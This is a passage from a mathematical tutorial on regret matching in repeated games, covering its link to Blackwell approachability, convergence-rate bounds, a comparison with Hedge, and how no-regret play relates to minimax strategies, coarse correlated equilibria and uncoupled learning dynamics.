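After the two rounds of rock-paper-scissors that started with x_1 = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the cumulative regret vector was (−3/4, 5/4, 1/4). Its positive part, (0, 5/4, 1/4), sums to 3/2, so the player's next strategy is (0, 5/6, 1/6). Paper gets five times the probability of scissors because its regret is five times as large, and rock gets zero probability because its regret is negative.

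The general method has to solve a zero-sum game in every round, but regret matching needs only an addition, a comparison with zero and a division for each action. Farina (2023), in *Blackwell Approachability*, calls it lucky that the vector p is itself a mixed strategy, with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. This may not hold when the player chooses from some other convex set. *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* (2021) describes a broader class of algorithms for that case, which Abernethy and colleagues introduced. Regret matching also has no parameter to tune. It depends only on the proportions of the positive regrets, so dividing them by t or measuring utility in different units doesn't change the strategy.

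Regret matching is the only forcing strategy because the opponent can produce any utility vector in the interval. If the game restricts the opponent, other forcing strategies may exist. For example, if the first of two actions always earns 1 more than the second, playing the first action forces every half-space that the proof needs, whatever the current regrets are. The player has to know the game in advance to use this strategy, whereas regret matching uses only the utility vectors of past rounds.

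The formula also gives a second existence proof, which avoids the minimax theorem. A half-space w · z ≤ c contains the orthant only if w has no negative entry and c is at least 0. If w had a negative entry, making that coordinate of z very negative would make w · z arbitrarily large. For each remaining w, playing w divided by the sum of its entries makes w · g equal to 0, which forces the half-space. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) states the rule in this general form. The distance recursion doesn't use the minimax theorem either, so Blum and Mansour's derivation of that theorem from the existence of no-regret play is not circular.

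### Why the payoff meets the regrets at a right angle

Blackwell's proof requires only that the product of w_t and the next payoff be at most 0. Regret matching makes it exactly 0:

R_t⁺ · g_{t+1} = 0 for every utility vector u_{t+1}.

For any strategy, the instantaneous regrets weighted by the player's probabilities sum to zero, so x_{t+1} · g_{t+1} = 0. Regret matching makes x_{t+1} proportional to R_t⁺, so R_t⁺ · g_{t+1} = 0 as well.

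With two actions, the equation can be drawn in the plane. If the average regrets are (0.3, 0.4), regret matching plays (3/7, 4/7). For a utility vector (u_1, u_2), the next regret vector is (u_1 − u_2) times (4/7, −3/7). The opponent controls this vector's length and sign, but it always lies on the line 0.3a + 0.4b = 0, the boundary of the half-space. With more actions, the opponent can choose from more directions, but they all lie in the half-space's boundary, which is perpendicular to R_t⁺.

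For other targets, the payoff can land strictly inside the half-space, and the average then moves towards the target faster than the proof requires. In the diagonal game, for example, a player who plays 1 to catch up gains on any opponent who plays less than 1. Under regret matching no such gain is possible. Blackwell's proof drops a term because it can only help, and here that term is always zero.

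*Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) derives the equation using calculus. It uses the sum of the squares of the positive entries of R_t, which is the squared distance from R_t to the orthant. The gradient of this function, the direction in which it rises fastest, is 2R_t⁺. Blackwell's condition requires that the next regret vector have no positive component along the gradient, and regret matching makes that component zero. A small step at a right angle to the gradient hardly changes the function, but the regrets still grow because the steps are not infinitely small.

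The squared length of the positive part can therefore grow by at most the squared length of the new regret vector:

|R_{t+1}⁺|² ≤ |R_t⁺ + g_{t+1}|² = |R_t⁺|² + |g_{t+1}|².

The equality is Pythagoras's theorem. The inequality holds because R_t is nowhere larger than R_t⁺, so adding g_{t+1} and discarding the negative entries can't give a longer vector than R_t⁺ + g_{t+1}. It is strict when an action with negative regret uses some of its new regret to get back to zero, or when an action's regret falls below zero and the rule discards the excess. Adding up all the rounds gives

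|R_T⁺|² ≤ |g_1|² + … + |g_T|²,

and the rate of convergence follows from bounding each term by L and n.

The same right angle also keeps the length of R_t⁺ from falling. Since g_{t+1} is orthogonal to R_t⁺, we have R_t⁺ · R_{t+1} = R_t⁺ · R_t = |R_t⁺|². Replacing the negative entries of R_{t+1} with zeros can only increase this product, so R_{t+1}⁺ is at least as long as R_t⁺. Under regret matching, the average regret therefore tends to zero only because the number of rounds grows faster than this length.

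### When no regret is positive

If no entry of R_t is positive, the average already lies in the target. Then P = 0, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Blackwell's strategy allows any choice here. Farina's version of the algorithm returns any mixed strategy, and a common choice is the uniform one.

This case always arises in round 1, when the player has no regrets yet. It can last longer. A player who starts with the best action against u_1 has no positive regret after round 1 and may again play anything in round 2. But once some regret is positive, the length of the positive part is above zero and can't fall, so at least one regret stays positive in every later round and the player never again chooses arbitrarily.

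It also follows that once a player who uses regret matching falls behind the best fixed action, the player can't finish ahead of it. After the regrets leave the orthant, they approach it from outside but never re-enter it. All of this assumes that the player measures regret against the mixed strategy. If the player measures it against the action drawn, the right angle holds only on average over the draw, and a lucky draw can take the regrets back into the orthant.

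### Three rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the player starts with the uniform strategy and the opponent plays paper, rock and scissors in turn. Vector entries are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round t | Strategy x_t | Opponent | Instantaneous regret g_t | Cumulative regret R_t | Squared length of R_t⁺ | Squared lengths of g_1 to g_t, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | paper | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
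| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | rock | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | scissors | (5/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) | 25/3 | 31/3 |

After round 1 only scissors has positive regret, so the player puts all the probability on it and loses to rock. The regret vector of round 2 is (1, 2, 0). Its inner product with the positive part of the previous cumulative regret, (0, 0, 1), is 0, because the regret for an action doesn't change in a round when the player is certain to play it. In round 3 the player mixes paper and scissors in the ratio 2 to 1. The opponent plays scissors, which lowers the regret for paper by 1/3 and raises the regret for scissors by 2/3, so the inner product is again 2 · (−1/3) + 1 · (2/3) = 0.

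The last two columns differ by 1 after the first round and by 2 from then on. In round 1 rock's regret falls to −1, and a negative entry doesn't count towards the positive part. In round 2 rock gains 1, which brings its regret back to zero, so the gain doesn't count either. In round 3 no regret starts or ends below zero, so the squared length grows by exactly |g_3|² = 10/3, from 5 to 25/3.

All three actions end with a regret of 5/3, because each would have earned 0 over the three rounds, with one win, one loss and one tie, while the player's strategies earned 0 − 1 − 2/3 = −5/3. The largest average regret is 5/9, about 0.56, and the distance to the orthant is √3 times as large, about 0.96. With three actions, this ratio cannot exceed √3.

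Because the regrets are equal, the player returns to the uniform strategy in round 4. If the opponent plays paper again, the regrets become (2/3, 5/3, 8/3). The largest average regret rises from 0.56 to 0.67, but the distance falls from 0.96 to 0.80. Blackwell's proof bounds the distance, so the largest average regret can rise for a while as the distance falls, though it never exceeds the distance.

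Regret matching also works on Farina's alternating sequence, where fictitious play fails. Suppose the player again starts with the first action. The cumulative regrets after rounds 1 to 5 are (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (0.67, 1.17), (1.30, 0.80) and (0.92, 1.42). The external regret is then 1.42, compared with 2.5 for fictitious play. The two regrets differ by 1/2 under any strategy on this sequence, but this difference becomes small relative to the regrets as they grow. The player's mix therefore settles near half and half instead of jumping from one action to the other. After 100 rounds the external regret is about 5.3, compared with 50 for fictitious play.

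### Where the rule and its name came from

Blackwell applied his theorem to regret from the start. In *Controlled Random Walks*, a three-page paper for the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in September 1954, he stated the theorem and deduced from it "a result of Hannan and Gaddum". The congress volume appeared in 1956, a year before Hannan's own paper. According to *Celebratio Mathematica*, the congress ran from 2 to 9 September. The *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* received Blackwell's full proof on 14 September.

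Blackwell used a different vector payoff from the regret vector. If the opponent has s actions, the payoff has s + 1 entries. When the opponent plays action j, the first s entries are all 0 except for a 1 in position j, and the last is what the player earned. The average payoff consists of the frequencies q of the opponent's actions, followed by the player's average earnings y. Let h(q) be what the best single action would earn on average against an opponent with those frequencies. The target is the set of points (q, y) with y ≥ h(q). Against Neller and Lanctot's biased opponent, the player must bring y up to h(q) = 0.1.

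This target is convex because h is the maximum of several linear functions. For every q, the player has a reply that gives a point in the target, since the best action against q gives (q, h(q)). Blackwell deduced from these replies, in a few lines, that the target is approachable.

In this version the player has to know the game's payoffs to locate the target, and the nearest point in it has no simple formula. Hart and Mas-Colell put the game's payoffs in the vector of regrets instead of the target. The target is then the same orthant in every game with n actions, and the player needs only the utility vector of each round. Blackwell proved that no-regret play exists and gave a general method for it, but did not find the rule of playing in proportion to regret.

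Hart and Mas-Colell stated that rule in 2000, in the discussion at the end of *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, as a "particularly simple procedure" suggested by Blackwell's theorem. Their Theorem B states that a player who follows it has no regret, whatever the other players do. They omitted the proof because it is similar to that of Theorem A, which concerns conditional regrets, the gains a player missed by not replacing one action with another whenever they chose the first. In Theorem A, the payoff vector has an entry for each ordered pair of different actions, and the target is again the nonpositive orthant. The player finds the strategy by solving a system of linear equations in every round, and Blackwell's condition again holds with equality. With one entry per action, the system reduces to the proportional rule.

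The name "regret-matching" originally referred to a different procedure. The abstract of Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 paper uses it for players who "may depart from their current play" with probabilities proportional to conditional regrets. Such a player usually repeats the last action. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that this procedure doesn't satisfy Blackwell's condition and only approximates it over many rounds, so their proof has to treat long blocks of rounds together. The same paper presents the rule that is Blackwell's strategy as a side result.

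Hart and Mas-Colell already called the rule of Theorem B "regret-matching" in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, and the name is still in use. They contrast it with most earlier no-regret strategies, including Hannan's, which are smoothed forms of fictitious play. Those strategies put most of the probability on the action with the best record, whereas regret matching gives some to every action that would have done better than the player did.

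The same paper describes a continuum of strategies in which regret matching is the case that corresponds to squared distance. If a player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to any vector of nonnegative weights, the next regret vector is perpendicular to those weights. The weights could be, for example, the squares or tenth powers of the positive regrets. The proof then has to measure progress by a sum of higher powers of the positive regrets, because the gradient of that sum points in the direction of the new weights. Higher powers put more of the probability on the action with the largest regret. In the limit, that action gets all the probability and the strategy becomes fictitious play, which lacks the guarantee.

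## How the utility range and the number of actions set the rate

Under regret matching, the squared length of R_T⁺, the positive part of the cumulative regret vector, is at most |g_1|² + … + |g_T|², where g_t is the regret vector of round t. The external regret never exceeds the length of R_T⁺, so a bound on the length of every g_t also bounds the external regret. Farina writes Ω for the largest length among g_1, …, g_T and proves that the external regret is at most Ω√T. To turn this into a number of rounds, we need a bound on Ω in a game with n actions and utility range L.

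It can be at most L√(n − 1). Let a be the smallest utility in u_t and b the largest, so that b − a ≤ L. The player's expected utility m = x_t · u_t lies between a and b, and

|g_t|² = (u_{t,1} − m)² + … + (u_{t,n} − m)².

For a fixed utility vector, this sum is a parabola in m that opens upwards, so it is largest at one end of the interval, m = a or m = b. If m = a, the worst action contributes 0 and each of the other n − 1 actions contributes at most L². If m = b, the best action contributes 0 and the others again contribute at most L² each. In both cases |g_t|² ≤ (n − 1)L², so the external regret after T rounds is at most

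L√((n − 1)T).

A regret vector reaches the full length when the player puts all the probability on one action and every other action earns L more. It also reaches that length when every other action earns L less, but under regret matching that round doesn't change R_t⁺, because the other regrets were already zero or negative.

In rock-paper-scissors L = 2 and n = 3, so |g_t|² is at most 8. The bound on external regret after three rounds is 2√6, about 4.9, while the actual regret in the earlier example was 5/3.

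Papers often state the slightly larger bound L√(nT), which is quicker to prove. Each of the n entries of g_t lies between −L and L, so the squared length of g_t is at most nL². *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) proves the bound this way for L = 1, by tracking half the squared length of the positive part. With many actions the two bounds almost agree, but with two actions the larger one requires twice as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. Kroer divides the regret vectors by √n so that they fit into a ball of radius 1, then applies the general theorem, whose rate is 2/√T. For utilities between 0 and 1, this bounds the average regret by 2√(n/T), which requires about four times as many rounds as the direct argument.

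### How many rounds are enough

Dividing by T, the average regret is at most L√((n − 1)/T). It is therefore no larger than ε once

T ≥ L²(n − 1)/ε².

For an average regret of 0.01 in rock-paper-scissors, the bound gives 4 · 2/0.0001 = 80,000 rounds. Halving ε or doubling L quadruples the number of rounds, and doubling the number of actions roughly doubles it. In sequential games such as poker, a bound of this kind applies at every decision point, and the total regret is at most the sum of these bounds.

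### Why the player needn't know the range

The utility range L appears in the bound but not in the regret matching rule. The rule uses only the proportions between the positive regrets, so it gives the same play whether utilities are measured in cents or dollars. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) describe regret matching and its variants as parameter-free and scale-invariant in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*.

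Adding the same number to every action's utility in one round also changes nothing, because the number cancels in g_t. The proof above compares only utilities from the same round. If the weather moves a farmer's earnings from every crop up or down by 1,000 from year to year, but the earnings from any two crops never differ by more than 1 in the same year, the bound holds with L = 1.

The range can also vary from round to round. If L_t is the range in round t, the same proof gives an external regret of at most

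√((n − 1)(L_1² + … + L_T²)).

Suppose the utilities of two actions differ by at most 1 in 9,999 rounds and by 100 in a single round. Using L = 100 for every round gives a bound of 1 on the average regret after 10,000 rounds. Using each round's own range instead, the squares sum to at most 9,999 + 10,000 = 19,999, so the bound is √19,999 / 10,000, or about 0.014. The player doesn't need to know in advance whether or when a high-stakes round will come.

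### Utilities without a limit

Like approachability in general, the no-regret guarantee can fail when payoffs grow without limit. Take two actions, and suppose that in round t the opponent assigns a payoff of 3^t to the action that the player is less likely to choose and 0 to the other. The player's expected payoff in round t is at most 3^t/2, so the expected total over T rounds is less than 3/4 of 3^T. The action with the nonzero payoff in round T would have given a total of at least 3^T. The external regret is therefore more than 3^T/4, and the average regret grows without limit. This holds for every strategy, because the argument doesn't depend on how the player chooses.

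Regret matching, started from the uniform strategy, has an external regret of 1.5, 7.5, 24 and 75 after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4. Even relative to the stakes, the regret doesn't go to zero, because it is always more than a sixth of what the best action would have earned.

Every inequality in the proof still holds here, but the sum L_1² + … + L_T² no longer grows in proportion to T. Each term is nine times the one before, so the last term is larger than all the earlier ones combined, and the square root of the sum is of order 3^T. If the range in round t is instead the fourth root of t, the regret is at most of order T^(3/4), and the average regret tends to zero.

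### Why 1/√T is the best rate against arbitrary opponents

Hart and Mas-Colell remark that no player can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√T. Even if the other players repeat a fixed mixed strategy, the average regrets fluctuate by order 1/√T, by the central limit theorem.

For example, a player might have two actions and face a utility vector set each round by a fair coin, (1, 0) after heads and (0, 1) after tails. Whatever the player does, the expected utility is 1/2 per round, or T/2 over T rounds. The better action in hindsight earns the larger of the number of heads and the number of tails, which on average exceeds T/2 by about 0.4√T. The player's expected regret is therefore about 0.4√T, so at least one coin sequence gives at least that much regret. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn use the same argument to prove that every algorithm has regret of order √T on some sequence, even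 with two actions. Regret matching guarantees regret of at most √T in this game, so its worst-case regret is within a factor of about 2.5 of the lowest that any strategy could guarantee.

A player can have regret of this kind without having made a mistake. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, every strategy earns 0 on average. After T rounds, though, one action will by chance have earned more than the others, and the expected external regret is about 0.85√T, compared with a bound of about 2.83√T for rock-paper-scissors.

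These lower bounds apply when the opponent can produce arbitrary or random utilities. When both players use suitable learning rules, the utilities are more predictable, and some rules converge faster than 1/√T.

### Hedge and the number of actions

Another algorithm, however, has a much better dependence on n. *Hedge*, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, plays action i with probability proportional to exp(ηR_{t,i}), where R_{t,i} is the action's cumulative regret and η is the positive *learning rate*. Every action has positive probability, even if its regret is negative.

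The proof for Hedge follows the logarithm of the average weight,

Φ_t = ln[(exp(ηR_{t,1}) + … + exp(ηR_{t,n}))/n],

which starts at 0. In each round it grows by the logarithm of the average of exp(ηg_{t,i}), weighted by the player's own probabilities. Under those probabilities the instantaneous regrets average to zero, and they lie in an interval of length L. A lemma of Wassily Hoeffding limits the growth in that situation to η²L²/8. After T rounds, Φ_T is therefore at most Tη²L²/8. It is also at least η times the external regret minus ln n, since the average of n weights is at least 1/n times the largest one. Combining the two gives

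external regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηL²T/8.

The best learning rate, η = √(8 ln n/T)/L, gives a bound of L√(T ln n/2). Farina derives a bound of the same form with a looser constant.

In this proof n appears only in the starting term ln n, while in the proof for regret matching each round can add (n − 1)L² to the squared length. Hedge guarantees an average regret of at most ε after L² ln n/(2ε²) rounds. With n = 1000, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 34,500 rounds, compared with 9.99 million from the bound for regret matching.

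No algorithm can have a substantially better bound than Hedge. Suppose an independent fair coin toss sets each action's utility in each round to 0 or 1. The player's expected total utility is then T/2 whatever the algorithm, and the best of the n actions beats that by an amount that approaches √(T ln n/2) when T and n are both large.

Hedge, however, needs a tuned learning rate η. A player who doesn't know T can lower η as the rounds pass, which raises the regret bound by a constant factor. Not knowing the range L is harder to handle. With 1000 actions, 34,500 rounds and L = 1, the best learning rate is 0.04. If the range is actually 10 and the player keeps this rate, the bound on the average regret is about 0.5, instead of the 0.1 that the right rate would give. If the range is actually 0.1, the bound is again about five times what the right rate would give. Regret matching would play identically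 in all three cases.

### A sequence on which regret matching pays the full price

The comparison so far is between two upper bounds. On some sequences, regret matching does not do much better than its own bound. For example, suppose n is even, the player starts with the uniform strategy, and the opponent proceeds in two phases.

In the first phase, the opponent gives a utility of 1 to half of the actions in odd rounds and to the other half in even rounds. After every even round, all n regrets equal a common value r. After four rounds r is 1, and each further pair of rounds increases r by 1/(4r), so r² increases by slightly more than 1/2. After S rounds, for even S ≥ 4, r is at least √S/2. The positive part of the regret vector has n entries equal to r, so its length is at least √(nS)/2.

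In the second phase, the opponent gives utility 1 to the first action and 0 to the others for k rounds, where k is √(nS)/2 rounded up. Each round raises the first action's regret by exactly 1 relative to every other regret, so it ends k above the others. If the first action's regret is then at least k, the external regret is at least √(nS)/2. If it is less than k, all the other regrets are negative, so the length of the positive part equals the first action's regret. This length never falls under regret matching, so the external regret is again at least √(nS)/2.

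When S is much larger than n, the second phase is short compared with the first, and the external regret after T = S + k rounds is about ½√(nT). The upper bound, √((n − 1)T), is only about twice as large, so a tighter analysis of regret matching could not remove the factor √n.

With 1000 actions, a first phase of 2,450,250 rounds followed by a second phase of 24,750 leaves an average regret of at least 0.01 after 2,475,000 rounds. A sharper proof therefore could not lower the bound of 9.99 million rounds below 2,475,000. Hedge, tuned for the same 2,475,000 rounds, guarantees an average regret of about 0.0012.

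The delay occurs because regret matching assigns probability in proportion to positive regret. When the second phase begins, the first action has one thousandth of the probability. It reaches one half when its regret equals the sum of the other 999, which takes about 24,700 rounds. Under Hedge, the first action's weight relative to the others grows exponentially with its lead, so at the tuned learning rate of 0.0047 it reaches half of the probability after about 1,460 rounds.

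An opponent has to arrange the payoffs carefully to produce this result. Farina still counts regret matching and its variants among the most practical algorithms for learning in games. The gap between √(n − 1) and √(ln n/2) is also small when a decision point has only a few actions.

### Where the square root of n comes from

Blackwell's proof bounds the Euclidean distance from the average regret vector to the nonpositive orthant, but external regret depends only on the vector's largest entry. Dann, Mansour and colleagues point out in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) that external regret, when positive, equals T times the distance to the orthant in the *maximum norm*, which measures a vector by its largest entry in absolute value.

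The Euclidean distance can be up to √n times the maximum-norm distance. If each of 1000 actions has an average regret of 0.01, the maximum-norm distance is 0.01 and the Euclidean distance is about 0.32. A player who keeps the Euclidean distance at 0.32 may have 1000 regrets of 0.01 or a single regret of 0.32. The opponent in the two-phase sequence turns the first case into the second.

Shimkin (2016), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, gives a way to change the norm. The Euclidean distance from a point z to a closed convex set S is the largest value of w · z − h_S(w) over all vectors w of length at most 1, where h_S is the support function of S. For the orthant, h_S(w) is 0 when w has no negative entry and infinite otherwise. The distance from the average regret vector to the orthant is therefore the largest value of w · R_T/T over nonnegative vectors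 w of length at most 1.

For the maximum norm, the entries of w must instead sum to at most 1, so the candidates are the mixed strategies and scaled-down copies of them. In Shimkin's scheme, an online learning algorithm chooses a direction w_t in each round, and the player forces the half-space for that direction. For the orthant, this means playing w_t divided by the sum of its entries. The distance then shrinks as fast as the learning algorithm's average regret. Shimkin recovers Blackwell's strategy by letting that algorithm follow the leader over vectors of Euclidean length at most 1. When Hedge chooses directions among the mixed strategies, the player plays w_t itself, and the bound has √(ln n) in place of √n. According to *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020), Perchet adapted exponential weights to approachability in 2015,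 and the resulting algorithm minimises the maximum-norm distance.

Between the two norms lies the family of rules from Hart and Mas-Colell in which the player's probabilities are proportional to a power of the positive regrets. The power p − 1 corresponds to the norm that adds up the p-th powers of the entries and takes the p-th root. For p ≥ 2, the square of this norm of R_t⁺ grows by at most (p − 1)L²(n − 1)^(2/p) per round, so the external regret is at most

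L√((p − 1)T) (n − 1)^(1/p).

Regret matching is the case p = 2. A larger p reduces the effect of n but increases the factor p − 1. For large n, the best choice is close to 2 ln n, which gives a bound of order L√(T ln n). These rules are scale-invariant, like regret matching.

The table lists the number of rounds that guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 when L = 1. The middle rule uses tenth powers, so p = 11.

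| Actions n | Regret matching | Tenth powers of regrets | Hedge, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 149,000 | 11,500 |
| 100 | 990,000 | 231,000 | 23,000 |
| 1000 | 9,990,000 | 351,000 | 34,500 |

The choice of norm also matters for the equivalence between approachability and no-regret learning that Abernethy and colleagues proved. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, attribute the weaker rate of √(nT), rather than √(T ln n), to the Euclidean norm, and show that the equivalence doesn't preserve rates in general. In some of their examples, the player can place the average payoff exactly in the target set, yet no algorithm can avoid regret in the problem that the reduction produces. To preserve the rate, they reduce approachability to a broader kind of regret, which compares the player's strategies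 with transformed versions that may not be valid strategies.

The disadvantage grows with the number of entries in the regret vector. *Swap regret* compares the player with every rule that replaces each action with some action, and there are n^n such rules, or ten billion for ten actions. The square root of that number is 100,000, while the square root of its logarithm is about 4.8. Hedge would still have to store ten billion weights. The 2023 paper by Dann and colleagues avoids this by using the fact that each of these regrets is a linear function of the same n² products, each an action's probability times an action's loss. With ten actions, the player can track 100 sums instead.

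## From small regret to equilibrium

A regret bound holds for one player, whatever the others do. If every player uses a no-regret strategy, all the bounds hold at once, and together they restrict the long-run pattern of play. The usual benchmark is a *Nash equilibrium*, a list of mixed strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of minimax strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and if both players have small regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. In other games, small regret leads to weaker kinds of equilibrium.

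### The gap identity in zero-sum games

Let A be the matrix of the first player's utilities, with a row for each of that player's actions and a column for each of the second player's. If the players use strategies x_t and y_t in round t, the first player's utility vector is Ay_t. The first player's expected utility is x_t · Ay_t, and the second player's is −x_t · Ay_t. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies, the means of x_1, …, x_T and of y_1, …, y_T.

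Let b be the most that the first player could earn against ȳ, and let c be the least that the second player could concede against x̄. When both play their average strategies, the first player earns x̄ · Aȳ, which lies between c and b. By best responding, the first player could gain b − x̄ · Aȳ and the second could gain x̄ · Aȳ − c. The *equilibrium gap* is the sum of these gains, b − c, and is zero exactly when x̄ and ȳ form a Nash equilibrium.

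Now let E be the total expected utility that the first player earned over the T rounds. Because expected utility is linear in the opponent's strategy, a fixed action would have earned T times what it earns against ȳ. The best fixed action would have earned Tb, so the first player's external regret is Tb − E. The second player earned −E, and that player's best fixed action would have earned −Tc, so the second regret is E − Tc. Adding the regrets cancels E and leaves T(b − c). Therefore

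equilibrium gap = (first player's regret + second player's regret) / T.

Zhang and colleagues state the identity in this form and trace the link between no-regret play and minimax strategies to a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire.

In the two-round example of rock-paper-scissors, the player used (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and had a regret of 5/4. The opponent played paper and then rock, which earned 1/4 in expectation. Paper in both rounds would also have earned 1/4, so the opponent had no regret. By the identity, the gap is (5/4 + 0)/2 = 5/8. We can check this with the average strategies, which are (5/12, 7/24, 7/24) for the player and (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the opponent. Paper is the best response to both. It earns 1/2 against the opponent's average and 1/8 against the player's, and 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

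If both players use regret matching with n actions each, the gap after T rounds is at most 2L√((n − 1)/T). In rock-paper-scissors this bound is 4√2/√T, which falls to 0.01 after 320,000 rounds. That is four times the 80,000 rounds needed to bring one player's average regret down to 0.01, because each player's regret must now fall to 0.005. The value v of the game lies between c and b, so x̄ earns at least v minus the gap against any opponent. A player who uses x̄ after those 320,000 rounds loses at most 0.01 a game on average, even to someone who knows x̄.

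The gap can't be negative, so the two regrets can't add up to less than zero. If one player does better than every fixed action, and so has negative regret, the other must have positive regret of at least the same size. The identity holds only if both players respond to the same pairs of strategies, so it fails when they update in turn.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

In a game that is not zero-sum, small regrets no longer guarantee that the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Instead, they restrict the *joint record*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions. With two players, the combination (j, k) has probability x_t(j) y_t(k) in round t, and its probability in the joint record is the mean of these probabilities over the T rounds. The players choose independently within each round, but their actions can be correlated in the record because they all respond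 to the same history.

A distribution over combinations is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player could gain on average by switching to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution. *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2026 tutorial on regret, explains the idea with a mediator who draws a combination from the distribution and tells each player their own part. Each player must decide whether to obey before hearing that part. In an *ε-coarse correlated equilibrium*, a player who refuses gains at most ε on average.

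Under the joint record, a player who obeys earns their average expected utility over the T rounds. A player who always plays action k earns what k would have earned on average in those rounds. The gain from switching to k is therefore the entry for k in the player's average regret vector R_T/T, so the joint record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, where ε is the largest average regret of any player. Under regret matching, ε is at most L√((n − 1)/T), where n and L are the largest number of actions and the largest utility range among the players. This bound does not depend on the number of players. If each player has three actions and a utility range of 2, 80,000 rounds are enough for ε = 0.01 with either two players or a hundred.

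The average strategies, taken separately, have no such guarantee. *Introduction* uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection and each chooses to stop or go. Stopping earns 0. Going earns 1 if the other driver stops and −5 if both go. Suppose one driver goes in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Each earns 1/2 per round, more than either fixed action would have earned, and the joint record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. If they chose independently with those probabilities, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and earn −1 each on average, although either could earn 0 by always stopping.

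Regret matching allows this pattern of play. Neither driver ever has a positive regret, and the rule permits any choice in that case.

Zero-sum games are an exception. Sorin (2021), in *Dynamics in Games*, shows that in every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each player earns at least what any fixed action would earn against the other's average strategy. The two average strategies are therefore minimax strategies, and the first player earns the value of the game.

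In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player may still gain by deviating after hearing a recommendation. In Sorin's example, both players of rock-paper-scissors always choose the same action, which is rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each. Each player earns 0 and would also earn 0 by always playing one fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock, and would do better to play paper.

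The recommended actions can even be *strictly dominated*, meaning that another action earns more whatever the others do. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, earning 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and each can also throw away 0.1. A mediator flips a fair coin and tells both players to play the side it shows and throw away 0.1. Each earns 0.9 if they follow. No fixed action earns more than 1/2 against the distribution of recommended actions, so that distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each player would always earn more by playing the same side and keeping the 0.1.

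### Why learning may not reach a Nash equilibrium

Regret matching requires each player to know only their own utilities. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' utility functions. They prove that no uncoupled rule of a certain smooth kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single Nash equilibrium.

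One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player earns 0 for matching the next player and 1 for mismatching, except that player i earns a_i, a number close to 1, for playing the first action when the next player plays the second. Three players can't all mismatch, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation. In the only equilibrium, everyone is indifferent between their actions. Player 3 is indifferent only if player 1 plays the first action with probability a_3/(1 + a_3). Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's utilities, which player 1's rule can't use.

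Suppose every a_i is 1, so that in equilibrium all three players play each action with probability 1/2. If player 1's probability changes to 0.51, the new strategies are the equilibrium of a second game in which a_3 is 0.51/0.49, about 1.04. Player 1's utilities are the same in both games, so a rule that converges in the second game must leave player 1 at rest at 0.51 in the first game too. Player 1's own rule therefore never returns the strategy to 1/2, and the same is true of the other two players. Near the equilibrium, the rate at which a small ball of starting strategies changes volume is the sum of the three players' responses to their own displacements. That sum is zero, so the ball can't shrink to the equilibrium as convergence would require. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) starts from the same construction to study quantum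 games.

Earlier results had shown that particular rules, such as fictitious play, can fail to converge to Nash equilibrium. Those rules all have players move towards better replies. The 2003 theorem shows that any uncoupled rule can fail, whether or not it has this property. The theorem does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because each player's utilities determine the other's.

The theorem covers rules in continuous time that depend only on current strategies. Regret matching proceeds in rounds and keeps a memory of regrets, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled rules with random experimentation can reach equilibria in which no player randomises, where these exist, if players recall the last two rounds.

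Such rules can be very slow, though. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for some fixed ε, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each player has only two actions. The number of rounds regret matching needs to reach an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, by contrast, does not grow with the number of players. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that regret matching can also take exponentially long to reach a Nash equilibrium in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gains from changing action.

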